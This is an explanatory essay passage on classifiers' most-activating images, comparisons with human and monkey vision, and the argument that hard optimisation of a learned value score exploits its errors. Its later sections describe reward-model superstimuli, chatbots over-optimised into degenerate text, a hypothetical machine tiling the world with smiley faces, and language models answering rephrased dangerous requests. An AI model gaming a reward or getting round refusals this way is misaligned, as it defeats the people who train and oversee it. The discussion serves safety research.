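In a hypothetical row of pictures, a frog at position 0 changes gradually into a bird at position 10, and only the two end pictures are real photographs. A person switches from "frog" to "bird" at 5. Classifier A switches at 2 and classifier B at 8, so they disagree between 2 and 8, and each matches the person on half of those pictures. If A switched at 5 like the person, the classifiers would disagree only between 5 and 8, and A would match the person on every picture.

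Reznik and colleagues checked this by simulating human answers from each classifier's predictions, with about as much variation as real people showed. Each classifier matched 85.5% to 87.9% of the answers simulated from its predictions on the pictures that targeted it. A classifier that categorised the pictures as an average person does would therefore have stood out, and none of the four did.

The 50% does not show how large the mismatch is, though. The search selects pictures that one of the classifiers gets wrong, so four classifiers that made equally many mistakes, each on different pictures, would all score about 50% whether those mistakes were common or rare. But such pictures don't seem to be rare among those that BigGAN can generate, since eight searches for each combination were enough to supply 991 of the 1,008.

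Seventeen other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures give a better estimate of the gap. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Since guessing would give 50%, the classifiers' agreement with people was a little over half as far above chance as people's agreement with one another. The classifiers agreed with each other only 67.2% of the time, so robust classifiers do not seem to share a single alternative way of sorting these pictures.

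Even this comparison may favour people somewhat, because the search chose pictures on which robust classifiers disagreed, and the further classifiers probably share some weaknesses with the four used in the search. People may have weaknesses too, but, as with metamers, nobody can search for them in the same way.

### Robust near photographs, free elsewhere

Suppose that robust training requires a classifier to give the same answer within a distance of 1 from any photograph. In the row from frog to bird, the boundary can then fall anywhere between 1 and 9. A classifier that switches at 2 and one that switches at 8 both label every photograph correctly and resist every permitted perturbation, but they disagree on more than half of the row.

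Real classifiers are even less constrained. The four classifiers in the 2026 experiment learned to resist changes of up to 4/255 in each pixel value. Changing every value by that much moves an image a distance of only about 6, whereas two photographs are typically 130 apart. Among the 17 further classifiers, accuracy under attack had no clear relation to agreement with people, although a sample this small could easily miss a moderate relation.

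This makes the success of Gaziv and colleagues more surprising, since their perturbations were ten times as long as those used in training. But the two results are compatible, because a direction that leads from "frog" towards "bird" for a robust classifier may do so for people as well, even if people and the classifier cross the boundary at different points. People needed about twice the perturbation, which fits this explanation.

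The type of robustness may also matter. The most effective networks in the 2023 experiment had been trained to resist perturbations of limited total length. Gaziv and colleagues found that networks trained with a limit on the change to each pixel were significantly worse at steering people towards a chosen category. Reznik and colleagues tested classifiers trained with this per-pixel limit, and the horse classifier that responded to blue sky was trained the same way. Classifiers trained with a limit on total length might therefore have done better in the 2026 test, but nobody has reported that comparison.

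The generator mixed two of the eight classes in every picture, so the test covers only blends, such as half lion and half race car, which people rarely have to classify. People also had to choose one of the two labels even if neither seemed right. Because the researchers had only one trained copy of each network, they could not tell whether a mismatch came from the network's design or from chance variation in training.

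### Classifiers that model the pictures themselves

The classifiers described so far are discriminative: they learn only to tell classes apart. A generative classifier learns what pictures of each class look like. If all classes are equally common, it picks the class $c$ with the highest $p(x\mid c)$, the likelihood of the picture $x$ under that class. Its training also affects how it classifies images that fall between real photographs, such as a half-frog, half-bird picture, because it has to estimate how likely such a picture would be among frogs and among birds.

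In the digit experiment by Golan and colleagues, a generative classifier with a separate model for each digit best predicted people's ratings. But it was worse than the discriminative classifiers at predicting people's answers to ordinary handwritten digits. Using a separate model for each class also did not scale up to CIFAR-10, where the best predictor overall was a hybrid with both generative and discriminative training. The hybrid did significantly better than a standard classifier with the same architecture, so the difference probably came from the generative training or from a step in which the hybrid refined each picture before classifying it.

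Text-to-image models make it possible to try this on realistic photographs. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, turned three of them into classifiers: Imagen, Stable Diffusion and Parti. The first two are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. To classify a picture $x$, the researchers added noise to get $x_t$ and had the model restore the picture once for each class, with the prompt "A bad photo of a" followed by the class name. They chose the class whose restored picture $\tilde{x}$ came closest to the original:

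$$\hat{c} = \arg\min_c\ \mathbb{E}\big[\,w_t\,\|x - \tilde{x}(x_t, c)\|^2\,\big]$$

The average covers many samples of noise of different strengths, and $w_t$ sets how much each strength counts. Parti calculates the likelihood directly.

The tests used 17 sets of altered pictures, including sketches, silhouettes, blurred photographs and the pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture. Ninety people had already classified them in a laboratory. Besides accuracy, Jaini and colleagues measured error consistency, or whether a classifier is wrong about the same pictures as people:

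$$\kappa = \frac{o - e}{1 - e}$$

Here $o$ is how often the classifier and a person are both right or both wrong, and $e$ is how often that would happen by chance. If each is right 80% of the time, they would match on 68% of pictures by chance, so a match on 78% would give a $\kappa$ of about 0.31.

| Classifier | Shape chosen over texture | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
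| Imagen | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 69% | 0.26 |
| Parti | 92% | 58% | 0.23 |
| ViT-22B, a very large discriminative transformer | 87% | 80% | 0.26 |
| Standard ResNet-50 | 21% | 56% | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50 with noise in training and testing | 78% | 43% | 0.18 |

People chose shape 96% of the time, and all three generative classifiers were in the human range. Imagen's errors were also more like people's than those of any discriminative model in the comparison. All three classifiers did considerably worse than people on rotated pictures, and the same models have trouble generating an image of an upside-down dog.

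The last row of the table shows that a stronger preference for shape doesn't necessarily make a classifier more like people. Adding the kind of noise that diffusion models use raised a ResNet-50's shape score from 21% to 78% without any generative training, but its errors became less like people's. The noise hides fine texture more than large outlines. Imagen also worked with pictures only 64 pixels wide, which have little fine texture, and it did much worse than people on pictures that contained only fine detail. Its 99% shape score may therefore be due in large part to using coarse information. This is a further problem with the shape and texture test, in addition to those Burgert and colleagues described.

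The models also differ in size, training data, resolution and how they process text, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of generative training. A fair test would keep these fixed and change only the training objective.

### Varying the mixture

Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, carried out such a test with the same kind of hybrid that had done well on CIFAR-10. It makes use of something that an ordinary classifier leaves undetermined. The cat and dog scores of 3.5 and 1.5 in the earlier example give the same probabilities as scores of 13.5 and 11.5, because only the difference matters. The hybrid uses the overall level of the scores to represent how likely the picture itself is:

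$$p(x) \propto \sum_c e^{S_c(x)}$$

The second pair of scores would make the picture about 22,000 times as likely under the model as the first pair would. The same network can therefore learn both to label pictures and to tell likely pictures from unlikely ones.

The researchers trained 11 versions for each type of data, with the generative share of the training, $\alpha$, rising from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They then compared the networks with people in six ways:

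| Comparison with people | Best generative share |
|---|---|
| Which regions of a photograph matter | 0.3 |
| How glossy a surface looks | 0.5 |
| Which distorted patch looks more like the original | about 0.6 |
| Which altered photographs lead to errors | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Whether shape or texture decides the answer | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| How people's answers vary on ambiguous pictures | 0.8 |

The gloss result changed the interpretation of earlier work, in which a generative network had predicted people's ratings better than a discriminative one with a different architecture. With the architecture fixed, the purely discriminative version did better than the purely generative one, and an even mixture beat both, as well as the two networks from the earlier work. For distorted patches, a network with a share of 0.6 agreed best with people about which of two patches was closer to the original. In a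 related test of whether people would notice a distortion, it scored 57.5%, just below the 58.4% of the best discriminative network.

The best value falling between the two extremes in all six comparisons could be due to chance. If the best of the 11 versions were picked at random in each comparison, this would happen about 30% of the time. The purely generative version also never learned any labels, so it could not realistically do well in comparisons that depend on naming the object. Four of the six best values lie close to the middle, which is less likely to be luck, but the researchers trained only two or three copies of each version in most tests.

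The shape result is especially hard to interpret. Chang Ortega and colleagues report that the preference for shape rose steadily with the generative share, and that the best hybrids classified by shape nearly 70% of the time. This alone suggests that more generative training is better, up to the point where the network can no longer classify. The researchers also adjusted the test pictures to make them more likely under each network. This strengthened the preference for shape in networks with a generative share of at least 0.3 and made almost no difference to the purely discriminative one. That difference is better evidence that the generative training was responsible.

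These findings don't contradict the good results for Imagen, because the purely generative network in the 2026 study learned only which pictures are likely. Imagen learned from captioned pictures, so it has information about what distinguishes a picture of a dog from one of a clock. On altered photographs, Imagen and Stable Diffusion made errors more like people's than the hybrids did. Even Imagen's error consistency with people, 0.31, is below the about 0.39 typical between two people.

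None of these later comparisons included a search for pictures on which a generative classifier would fail. Golan and colleagues ran such a search on CIFAR-10. Their hybrid had no significant advantage over the robust classifiers on the resulting controversial pictures, and was clearly ahead only on ordinary photographs.

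## The same methods applied to people and to brains

A classifier's ideal input looks strange next to ordinary photographs. The fair comparison would be with a person's ideal input, the picture that would trigger that person's recognition of a cat more strongly than any real cat does, but nobody knows what that picture looks like.

An ideal input synthesised for a person or an animal might look quite odd. *Face neurons and super-normal stimuli* (Bhalla, 2022) gives an example from animal behaviour. Herring gull chicks peck at a red dot on their parents' bills to get food, and they peck even harder at a stick with an exaggerated red dot. Someone who knew only about the stick might conclude that the chicks' vision has little to do with gulls, although it works well enough for finding a parent's bill in the nest.

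To compare people and classifiers fairly, researchers would have to run the same procedure on both. They can't use gradient ascent on a person, but psychologists can recover something like an ideal input from people's choices.

### Looking for a letter in random noise

In one method, reverse correlation, people look for something in random noise. *Revealing the information contents of memory within the stimulus information representation framework* describes a version in which experimenters tell people that half the pictures contain a well-hidden face or letter S, although none of them does. By chance, some of the noise looks slightly more like what a person expects, and the person is then more likely to say yes. The experimenter averages the noise pictures that got each answer and subtracts one average from the other:

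$$c = \bar{n}_{\text{yes}} - \bar{n}_{\text{no}}$$

The result $c$ is an estimate of the template the person was using. In *Superstitious Perceptions Reveal Properties of Internal Representations* (2003), people were convinced they had seen an S in one experiment and a smile on a face in another. Gosselin and Schyns reconstructed both from the people's answers.

This template is a kind of activation pattern. Because the pixels of white noise are uncorrelated, it also matches the weights of an observer who only adds up weighted pixels. For the moth classifier, the method would return a pale moth on an unusually dark wall. It would return much the same template for a person who judged the moth's colour against the wall, so an odd-looking template can come from sensible vision.

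The method works only if people's answers depend on the noise. Laflamme and Enns (2019), in *Superstitious Perception*, asked people to use either an active or a passive strategy to look for a target in noise. Their false reports of the target were related to how much the noise resembled it only when they used the passive strategy. A convolutional network doing the same task behaved more like the passive group.

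Researchers can give a network far more trials than they can give a person. Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, showed a million noise pictures to a small network that read handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy. The average noise pictures for the digits 0 to 7 were easy to recognise, but those from a network trained on CIFAR-10 did not look like their classes. Averages from a simpler linear classifier looked nothing like digits, but were more accurate when used as templates to label real digits. They labelled 47.6% correctly, compared with 25.8% for the network's recognisable averages.

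Song, Qu and colleagues (2021) compared people and networks directly in *Implementation-Independent Representation for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks and Humans in Processing Faces*. They added random patterns to a face midway between the average man and the average woman, and had people and networks classify each result as male or female. Sixteen people judged 1,000 faces each. VGG-Face, a network first trained to identify individual people, classified 20,000. Its template had a correlation of 0.73 with the combined human template. For AlexNet, which was first trained to classify objects, the correlation was −0.04. A network with VGG-Face's architecture that was first trained on objects also produced a template unlike the human one, so the earlier training probably explains the difference.

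People and VGG-Face agreed mostly on coarse patterns, with a correlation of 0.87 at the coarsest scale and 0.11 at the finest. Part of this drop may be measurement error. Of the 4,092 numbers that defined each noise pattern, 12 belonged to the coarsest scale and 3,072 to the finest, so far more values had to be estimated from the same trials at the finest scale.

AlexNet's result is harder to interpret. When Song and colleagues used the templates to sort real faces, AlexNet's template tended slightly to label men as women and women as men, although AlexNet itself was right 89.3% of the time. The template is a poor description of how AlexNet sorts real faces, so the correlation of −0.04 is weak evidence that AlexNet's features differ from people's.

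### Choosing the better example, again and again

Sanborn and Griffiths (2007), in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People*, introduced a method that uses repeated choices instead of noise. A person sees two candidates, such as two animal shapes, and chooses the better example of a category $c$. The computer keeps the chosen shape $x$ and pairs it with a new candidate $x^*$, usually a variation on it. The method assumes that people choose in proportion to how well each candidate represents the category:

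$$P(\text{choose } x^*) = \frac{p(x^*\mid c)}{p(x^*\mid c)+p(x\mid c)}$$

If one shape is three times as typical of a giraffe as the other, a person should choose it 75% of the time. By a standard result in statistics, each shape will then be the current choice in proportion to $p(x\mid c)$ in the long run. *Uncovering mental representations with Markov chain Monte Carlo* (Sanborn, Griffiths and Shiffrin, 2010) used this method to estimate which shapes people associate with giraffes, horses, cats and dogs.

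The choices therefore lead to typical examples, whereas gradient ascent on a class score produces an extreme one. This difference alone may make a classifier's ideal input look stranger than the human result.

In *Capturing human category representations by sampling in deep feature spaces*, Peterson, Suchow and colleagues (2018) applied the method to realistic pictures by using a generator to draw the candidates. In a first test with faces, averaging the pictures people chose as "happy" gave a face with a full smile, while reverse correlation with the same number of trials gave one that barely showed its teeth. They then collected 41,600 choices from 650 people for ten categories, including "bird", "fish" and "car".

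The resulting categories were rough. Peterson and colleagues used the average for each category to sort photographs from the internet, about 500 per category, within two groups of five categories. The averages sorted 37% correctly in one group and 42% in the other, where guessing would give 20%. Reverse correlation gave 30% and 26%. People would presumably have named nearly all of these photographs correctly, so the method captured only a small part of what they know.

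The generator also acted as a strong image prior, so the experiment could not have found any strange patterns in people's ideal inputs. To compare a classifier with people fairly, researchers would have to search for the classifier's ideal inputs with the same generator.

### Images evolved for single neurons

Researchers can avoid relying on people's choices by recording from the brain. Some neurons in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects, respond more strongly to faces than to other things. In *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features* (2022), Bardon, Xiao and colleagues asked whether these "face neurons" detect faces as such or visual features that faces usually have.

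The study's images came from XDream, a method that works much like the evolutionary searches for fooling pictures. A generator draws a set of images, starting from noise, and a monkey views them while an electrode records a neuron's firing rate. The computer then combines and varies the most effective images to make the next set. The study used 39 images evolved for face neurons in four monkeys and 47 evolved for other neurons in five monkeys. A face neuron had to respond at least three times as strongly to faces as to other objects.

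The evolved images excited face neurons about as strongly as photographs of faces did, and sometimes more. One neuron fired 26 spikes per second above its resting rate for human faces and 64 for its evolved images. In six online experiments, people then judged the images. These are the results of two of them:

| Images | Share of "yes" answers to "Is there a face?" | How face-like, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
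| Photographs of faces | 94% | 4.9 |
| Faces redrawn by the same generator | 84% | 3.1 |
| Evolved for face neurons | 19% | 1.6 |
| Evolved for other neurons | 11% | 1.4 |
| Other objects | 5% | 1.2 |

The redrawn faces show that the generator could produce recognisable faces, so its style does not explain the low ratings. When people described the images evolved for face neurons in one word of their choice, they wrote "monkey" 14% of the time and "face" 4%. People gave photographs of monkey faces at least 3 out of 5, so a preference for monkey faces does not explain the low ratings either.

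Bardon and colleagues conclude that these neurons respond to visual features that usually accompany faces, and do not represent the meaning "face". On ordinary photographs, the neurons' responses rose with how face-like people found them, with an average correlation of 0.44. The mismatch between the neurons' responses and people's judgements became clear only when a search went beyond ordinary photographs, as often happens with networks.

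The experiment used monkeys' neurons but human raters, and monkeys might see more of a face in the evolved images than people do. Bardon and colleagues accept that many neurons together could represent faces as a category even if single neurons do not. A face neuron is therefore more like one unit inside a network than like the network's class score, and the study doesn't show what an ideal input for a whole brain would look like.

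*The neurons that mistook a hat for a face* reports that face neurons also respond to the place in a picture where a face ought to be, such as above a body, even if something else is there. But *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* found that when objects look like faces, the neurons respond more to the parts than to their face-like arrangement. Whether the region has special mechanisms for faces is still a central debate in the field, according to *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* (2026).

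### Guessing what the machine saw

Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed 200 people 48 of the pictures that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved to fool machines. For each picture, people guessed which of two labels the machine had chosen; the other label came from one of the remaining pictures. They were right 74% of the time, and 98% of them did better than chance. When people chose from all 48 labels, 88% still did better than chance, and the result was similar when the question was simply "What is this?" Zhou and Firestone conclude that people and machines classify such images in related ways.

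Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found much weaker agreement. In the version with 48 labels, matching the machine on two of the 48 pictures counted as beating chance. By this method, 45% of people would have seemed to agree with the machine even if they had guessed without seeing the pictures. On average, people chose the machine's label for about 10% of the pictures, compared with 2% by guessing, and nobody matched it on as many as half.

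The 74% accuracy with two labels and the 10% with 48 labels are both above chance, but they suggest very different amounts of overlap. If people either knew the answer or guessed blindly, they would have known it for about 48% of the pictures with two labels and only 8% with 48 labels. More likely, they noticed features that ruled out some labels. A round golden blob looks more like a bagel than a pinwheel, but it could also be many other things.

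Dujmović and colleagues tested this explanation by choosing alternatives that shared the picture's visible features. For example, a picture with a glowing orange curve, which the machine called a volcano, came with the alternatives "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Agreement fell from 49.8% with random alternatives to 28.5% with these, where guessing would give 25%. They also made new pictures that looked like television static, and people's choices on these were at chance. Zhou and Firestone, however, had found agreement on all eight of the static pictures they tested.

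The researchers picked the competing labels to make the test hard, so 28.5% doesn't measure typical agreement. But the machine had given "volcano" more than 99% confidence out of 1,000 classes. The experiments are good evidence that people notice some of the visible features in certain fooling pictures, but poor evidence that they combine those features as the machine does.

### A small push in the same direction

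Fooling pictures often contain shapes and colours that anyone can see. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, tested whether much fainter perturbations affect people too. They made the perturbations with a group of networks and capped the change in each pixel value at between 2 and 16 steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

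People saw two versions of the same photograph side by side for as long as they liked. In one experiment, the computer had perturbed one copy of a photograph, such as one of an omelette, towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some blocks of trials people had to pick the more cat-like copy, and in others the more truck-like one. Someone who always picked the more distorted copy therefore couldn't give the expected answers to both questions.

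With changes of at most 2 steps, people chose the expected copy 52% of the time. Under the same conditions, a network that was not used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. In three experiments with nearly 400 people each, the effect at this strength had a Cohen's $d$ (the average bias divided by how much people vary) of 0.18 to 0.20. Researchers usually call 0.2 small. Averaged over all four strengths, the bias was about four to six percentage points.

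The effect is small but reliable, and it appeared for every target class. It suggests that some of the non-robust features that affect networks also affect people, though very weakly. Veerabadran and colleagues think both respond to subtle statistical regularities in natural images. The perturbations changed which copy of an omelette photograph looked slightly more like a cat, but people who saw perturbed photographs one at a time still labelled them correctly almost every time.

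Perturbations from transformers influenced people more than those from convolutional networks. When people chose directly between the two, they preferred the transformer's version ($d = 0.91$). The transformer's perturbations followed the edges in the photograph more closely, and people's preference was weakly correlated with this difference.

### Searching a person one answer at a time

None of these experiments targets one person as precisely as an attack targets one network. A computer can calculate in a single pass how a network's class score depends on every pixel, while a person gives only one answer per trial.

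To see how much this matters, imagine an unrealistically easy case in which someone's yes or no depends only on a weighted sum of the pixels, with no mistakes or tiredness. After $N$ trials of reverse correlation with $d$ independent numbers in each picture, the cosine similarity between the estimated template and the true one would be about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \dfrac{\pi d}{2N}}}$$

For colour pictures made up of 150,528 numbers, 1,000 trials would give a similarity of about 0.06. Reaching 0.9 would take about a million trials, or 280 hours at one answer per second. Even then, the experimenter would have the equivalent of one gradient, which is enough for one step of a search like the one Feather and colleagues used to make metamers.

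Researchers can reduce the number of trials by using coarser noise or a generator, but both exclude some of the strange pictures a search might find. They can also combine answers from many people, but the resulting template may not fit any one of them. Recording from neurons gives a more detailed signal than a yes-or-no answer, but electrodes reach only a tiny fraction of the neurons involved.

An odd-looking ideal input doesn't by itself show that a classifier uses features foreign to people. Some neurons in monkeys' brains also respond strongly to images that people don't recognise as faces, and nobody has been able to run an equally thorough search on a whole person. People's ideal inputs may still look unlike those of classifiers, but the usual comparison with photographs can't settle the matter.

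For now, the most practical way to search for images that strongly affect people is to use a network as a stand-in for human vision, as Gaziv and colleagues did with robust classifiers. But this search can find only patterns that affect both the network and people, so it will miss any weaknesses in human vision that no network shares.

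## The argument from the most face-like image to learned human values

Some researchers who study the risks of advanced AI see a classifier's ideal input as a warning about machines that pursue a learned idea of what is good. The dispute over this warning goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who argued that human values are fragile and that a future shaped by almost the right values could still be worthless. For example, a powerful AI that valued experience but had no equivalent of boredom might fill the universe with copies of one excellent moment.

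In *But exactly how complex and fragile*, Katja Grace, who also studies these risks, doubted that learned values would fail in this way. Someone describing a face in writing may forget the nostrils, but a network trained on photographs of faces rarely leaves them out. She expected a learned description of a good future to be imperfect too, but much closer to the truth than one written by hand.

A commenter on her essay suggested checking whether the picture a classifier scores as most cat-like looks like a cat to people. Adversarial perturbations had already shown that people and networks can label the same image very differently, but perhaps such cases turn up only when an adversary looks for them. An AI pursuing its own imperfect idea of the good would be looking for whatever scored highest, not trying to fool itself. If the classifier's highest-scoring picture does look like a cat, then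 by analogy a machine's perfect utopia should also be pretty good.

In 2022 Grace returned to the comparison in a longer essay, this time using computer-generated faces that look like photographs of real people. Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied, "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". Readers disagreed about which image he meant. One predicted that the image rated most realistic by the network that checks a face generator's output would look very strange, but said they had not tested this.

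### The argument in steps

Neither Soares nor the commenter set the argument out formally, but it needs roughly these steps:

1. A network can learn a concept that agrees with ours on ordinary cases.
2. The case that scores highest on the learned concept may still be one that people would reject.
3. A system that optimises hard for the concept will look for that highest-scoring case.
4. Therefore, a concept of "good" learned in this way is unsafe to maximise.

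A concept can agree with ours on ordinary cases and still fail at the top because training reduces the average error, while a search takes advantage of the largest errors. Let $V(x)$ be how good an outcome $x$ really is and $\hat V(x)$ the score a network has learned to give it. If the two never differ by more than $\varepsilon$, then maximising the learned score is fairly safe. Write $x^*$ for the best outcome and $\hat x$ for the one with the highest score:

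$$V(\hat x)\ \ge\ \hat V(\hat x)-\varepsilon\ \ge\ \hat V(x^*)-\varepsilon\ \ge\ V(x^*)-2\varepsilon$$

The chosen outcome is at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best one. But the limit has to hold for every outcome the search can reach, and testing a sample of ordinary cases cannot establish that it does.

*Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024), an essay on adversarial perturbations, describes an experiment by Gilmer and colleagues in which the correct answer was known for every point. A network had to distinguish points on two concentric high-dimensional spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3. After training on a million points, it made no mistakes on 10 million new ones. But its decision boundary passed inside the smaller sphere or outside the larger one along most of the boundary's axes, so the network had to misclassify some points.

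Such errors matter more the harder a system searches. Suppose one plan in a million is disastrous but has a flaw that makes it outscore all the others. Picking a plan at random carries a one-in-a-million chance of disaster. Picking the highest-scoring of a thousand random plans raises the chance to about 0.1%, and with a million plans it rises to 63%. A search that follows a gradient could find the flawed plan much sooner.

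### How far the image results support it

Standard classifiers are good evidence that a concept can work on ordinary cases but fail on the inputs that score highest. They label photographs accurately, but those inputs usually look like noise unless the researcher adds an image prior.

However, it may be misleading to call such a picture "most cat-like". Training a classifier to tell cats from other things does little to make it rank one obvious cat above another, so the training constrains its highest scores least. A learned concept of "good" would have to rank good outcomes against better ones, so its training might constrain the highest scores more.

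Robust classifiers do better on the commenter's test, since their ideal inputs are often recognisable without a prior. But this is a low standard, because people can recognise a cat with five eyes, and a future with a comparable defect might be terrible. Robust classifiers also differ from people in how they sort pictures that lie between two classes, so they have not simply learned the human concept.

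*Ironing Out the Squiggles* connects these results to a 2018 exchange. Yudkowsky expected ordinary training to leave "weird squiggles" in whatever a network learns. He thought a powerful intelligence could find them and extra computing power would not remove them. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, thought adversarial training would probably work with a large enough network and dataset. The essay treats the fact that Gaziv and colleagues changed what people reported seeing as a sign that Christiano may be right, though the mismatch on pictures between two classes suggests that the problem is still far from solved.

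People replying to the essay have questioned whether adversarial training could be applied to values at all. Researchers can assume that a tiny change to a picture's pixels leaves its label the same. They have no equally safe rule for plans, because a small change, such as removing the agreement of the people involved, can turn a good plan into a bad one. Researchers could ask people to judge each altered plan, but this would be slow, and people may have weaknesses of their own that a search could find.

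The security researcher Nicholas Carlini, quoted by Willison (2024), takes the history of image classifiers as a warning. The goal of giving an altered picture its original label was simple, and failures were very easy to find, but researchers still struggled to produce effective defences. He sees a similar problem with language models, which may refuse a dangerous request but answer it when someone rephrases it.

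### Typical faces and highest-scoring faces

Several commenters objected that nobody makes realistic faces by maximising a face score. An image generator learns what faces are like and draws a typical one. If we want a generator's "most face-like" picture, they said, we should ask for its most probable one, and one of them did this by setting all of a generator's random inputs to zero. The result was an ordinary human face. (Strictly speaking, this gives the most probable input, which need not produce the most probable picture.)

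Others replied that drawing typical examples is the wrong model for a system that is trying to achieve something. A person who wants to write a very good essay wants the one that does best by some standard of quality, not the most probable one, which might just repeat one common word. That standard must therefore still work on essays unlike any the person has seen.

The generated faces support Grace's claim that learning from examples avoids the kind of omission a human author might make. They don't show that a learned score is safe to maximise, because they weren't made by maximising one. Whether Soares's test matters therefore depends on how future AI systems choose what to do. Some commenters expected these systems to work much like image generators, producing plausible plans instead of searching for the one with the highest score.

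### Staying close to what is typical

A system can also combine the two approaches. Let $p(x)$ be how probable an outcome is under a model of what is typical. The system can then choose outcomes with probability

$$q(x)\ \propto\ p(x)\,e^{\beta \hat V(x)}$$

where $\beta$ sets how much the score counts. Image generators use a classifier in a similar way when someone asks for a picture of a particular thing. Developers of chatbots often do something similar too, by training the chatbot to get high scores but penalising it for moving too far from the model they started with.

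Some commenters think this solves the problem. Others object that it works only by sacrificing quality for typicality, and that most really good futures would look strange to us now. One of them predicted that a generator trained on every kind of picture except faces would struggle to make a normal face, however strongly a face classifier guided it. An opponent replied that a planner could keep learning from its own new plans, and that people have little difficulty planning for unfamiliar futures.

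Both sides can find support in the same formula. Suppose typical outcomes score 0, and one outcome with a probability of one in a million scores 10. With $\beta = 1$ the system chooses the rare outcome about 2% of the time, and with $\beta = 2$ about 99.8% of the time. These percentages are the same whether the high score reflects a great discovery or an error in $\hat V$. A $\beta$ low enough to protect against rare errors also rules out rare successes, so finding unusual good outcomes safely still requires an accurate score.

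### The highest-scoring answers of reward models

The closest thing to a learned concept of "good" that researchers can examine today is a reward model. This is a network that reads a question and an answer and returns a number $r$ for how much people would prefer that answer. Developers train it on pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one, usually by assuming that

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

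Unlike a class score, $r$ ranks good answers against better ones. Developers also train chatbots to produce answers with a high $r$.

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) searched ten public reward models for their highest- and lowest-scoring answers to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The search covered every token, meaning every word or fragment of text that a model can read as a unit, which came to about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens depending on the model. Trying every token guarantees finding the highest score, which gradient ascent on an image does not.

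The top answers mostly make sense. One small model gave its highest scores to "LOVE", "felicity" and "love", followed closely by "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. Another model from the same developer scored "freedom" highest. The lowest-scoring answers were stranger. In the first model they were words for violence, slurs and, with no obvious explanation, "pathologist". In the second they were mainly fragments of computer code, but also included "homosexuals". The researchers suspect that terms for minority groups appear unusually often in the answers that people reject as harmful, and that the models therefore learn to give the terms themselves low scores.

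Christian and colleagues then compared the models with people, using 1.8 million choices by visitors to a website that asks which of two things they rank higher. The site covers more than 7,000 things, people and ideas. On average, a reward model put about 65% of pairs in the same order as the visitors did, where chance would give 50%, while two reward models gave the same order for about 78%. Five of the ten models put "Unconditional love" first, but one put "Sports bra" first. The visitors ranked "Black people" around 200th, while the models ranked it 6,591st on average. Some of the disagreement may arise because the visitors were not a representative sample and saw pictures that the models did not.

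The sensible top answers are evidence against the view that a learned score is always highest for an input that people would find foreign. But the vocabulary restricts the search, much as a strong image prior does. Many tokens are words that people use, so a single token leaves little room for the textual equivalent of noise. Sequences of three tokens leave far more, because a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens allows about 17 quadrillion of them.

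For these longer answers, the researchers used gradients to choose which tokens to swap. In the first model, "LOVE" scored 4.56 alone and 9.05 with a pair of asterisks on each side. By the formula above, about 99% of people should prefer the version with asterisks. Chatbots often use asterisks to mark bold text, so the model may have learned to give higher scores to answers that look carefully formatted.

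Still longer answers to "What is the best thing ever?" mentioned love, beauty and friendship, but in broken sentences with stray symbols. For "What is the worst thing ever?", one of the best-scoring answers ended "This famous response WINS!" Christian and colleagues compare such strings to the superstimuli found for vision networks. The strings are more like the many-eyed cat than like noise, since anyone can see what they are about but few people would call them good answers. However, the researchers did not ask people to rate the strings, and they searched for longer ones with only one model.

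Christian and colleagues cite earlier work on training that also supports the argument. Chatbots trained too hard against a reward model began to produce degenerate text. The argument predicts this pattern, in which a score is useful for ordinary answers but becomes unreliable once a system optimises hard enough for it. The reward models were imperfect models of which answers people prefer, a much narrower matter than what makes a future good.

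### Where faces and values differ

People can judge almost perfectly whether a picture shows a face, but they are less reliable at judging whether a plan will turn out well. A network trained on their judgements of plans could match them exactly and still give high scores to plans that only look good. In this respect, the comparison with faces understates the problem with learned values. Even if the most face-like image looked perfectly human, the highest-scoring plan might look good to people and still turn out badly.

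Other commenters thought the comparison was irrelevant because it concerns what an AI knows. They argued that a sufficiently capable AI will learn what people value just as it learns chemistry, and that the hard part is making it care about those values. Their opponents pointed out that Yudkowsky himself had described the problem in 2008 as communicating a category such as "good", which no set of examples fully defines. If examples convey such categories better than he expected, one obstacle is smaller than it seemed.

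An older proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard connects the two problems. He suggested training machines to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then making that happiness their goal. Yudkowsky replied that such a machine might cover everything within reach with tiny smiley faces. Hibbard thought that a machine so good at reading people would never confuse a smiley face with a happy person. But the machine could know the difference and still make smiley faces, if its goal was a high score from the recogniser and the recogniser scored smiley faces highly.

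Soares later argued in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* that trained minds end up caring about odd things that went along with what their training rewarded, rather than the rewarded thing itself. For example, natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, and they came to love ice cream, but only when it is frozen. If he is right, an AI might never try to maximise its learned concept of "good", so we could learn little about what it will do from a reassuring picture of that concept's maximum. The pictures matter most for systems that use a learned score as their target, as in Hibbard's proposal or the training of chatbots with reward models.

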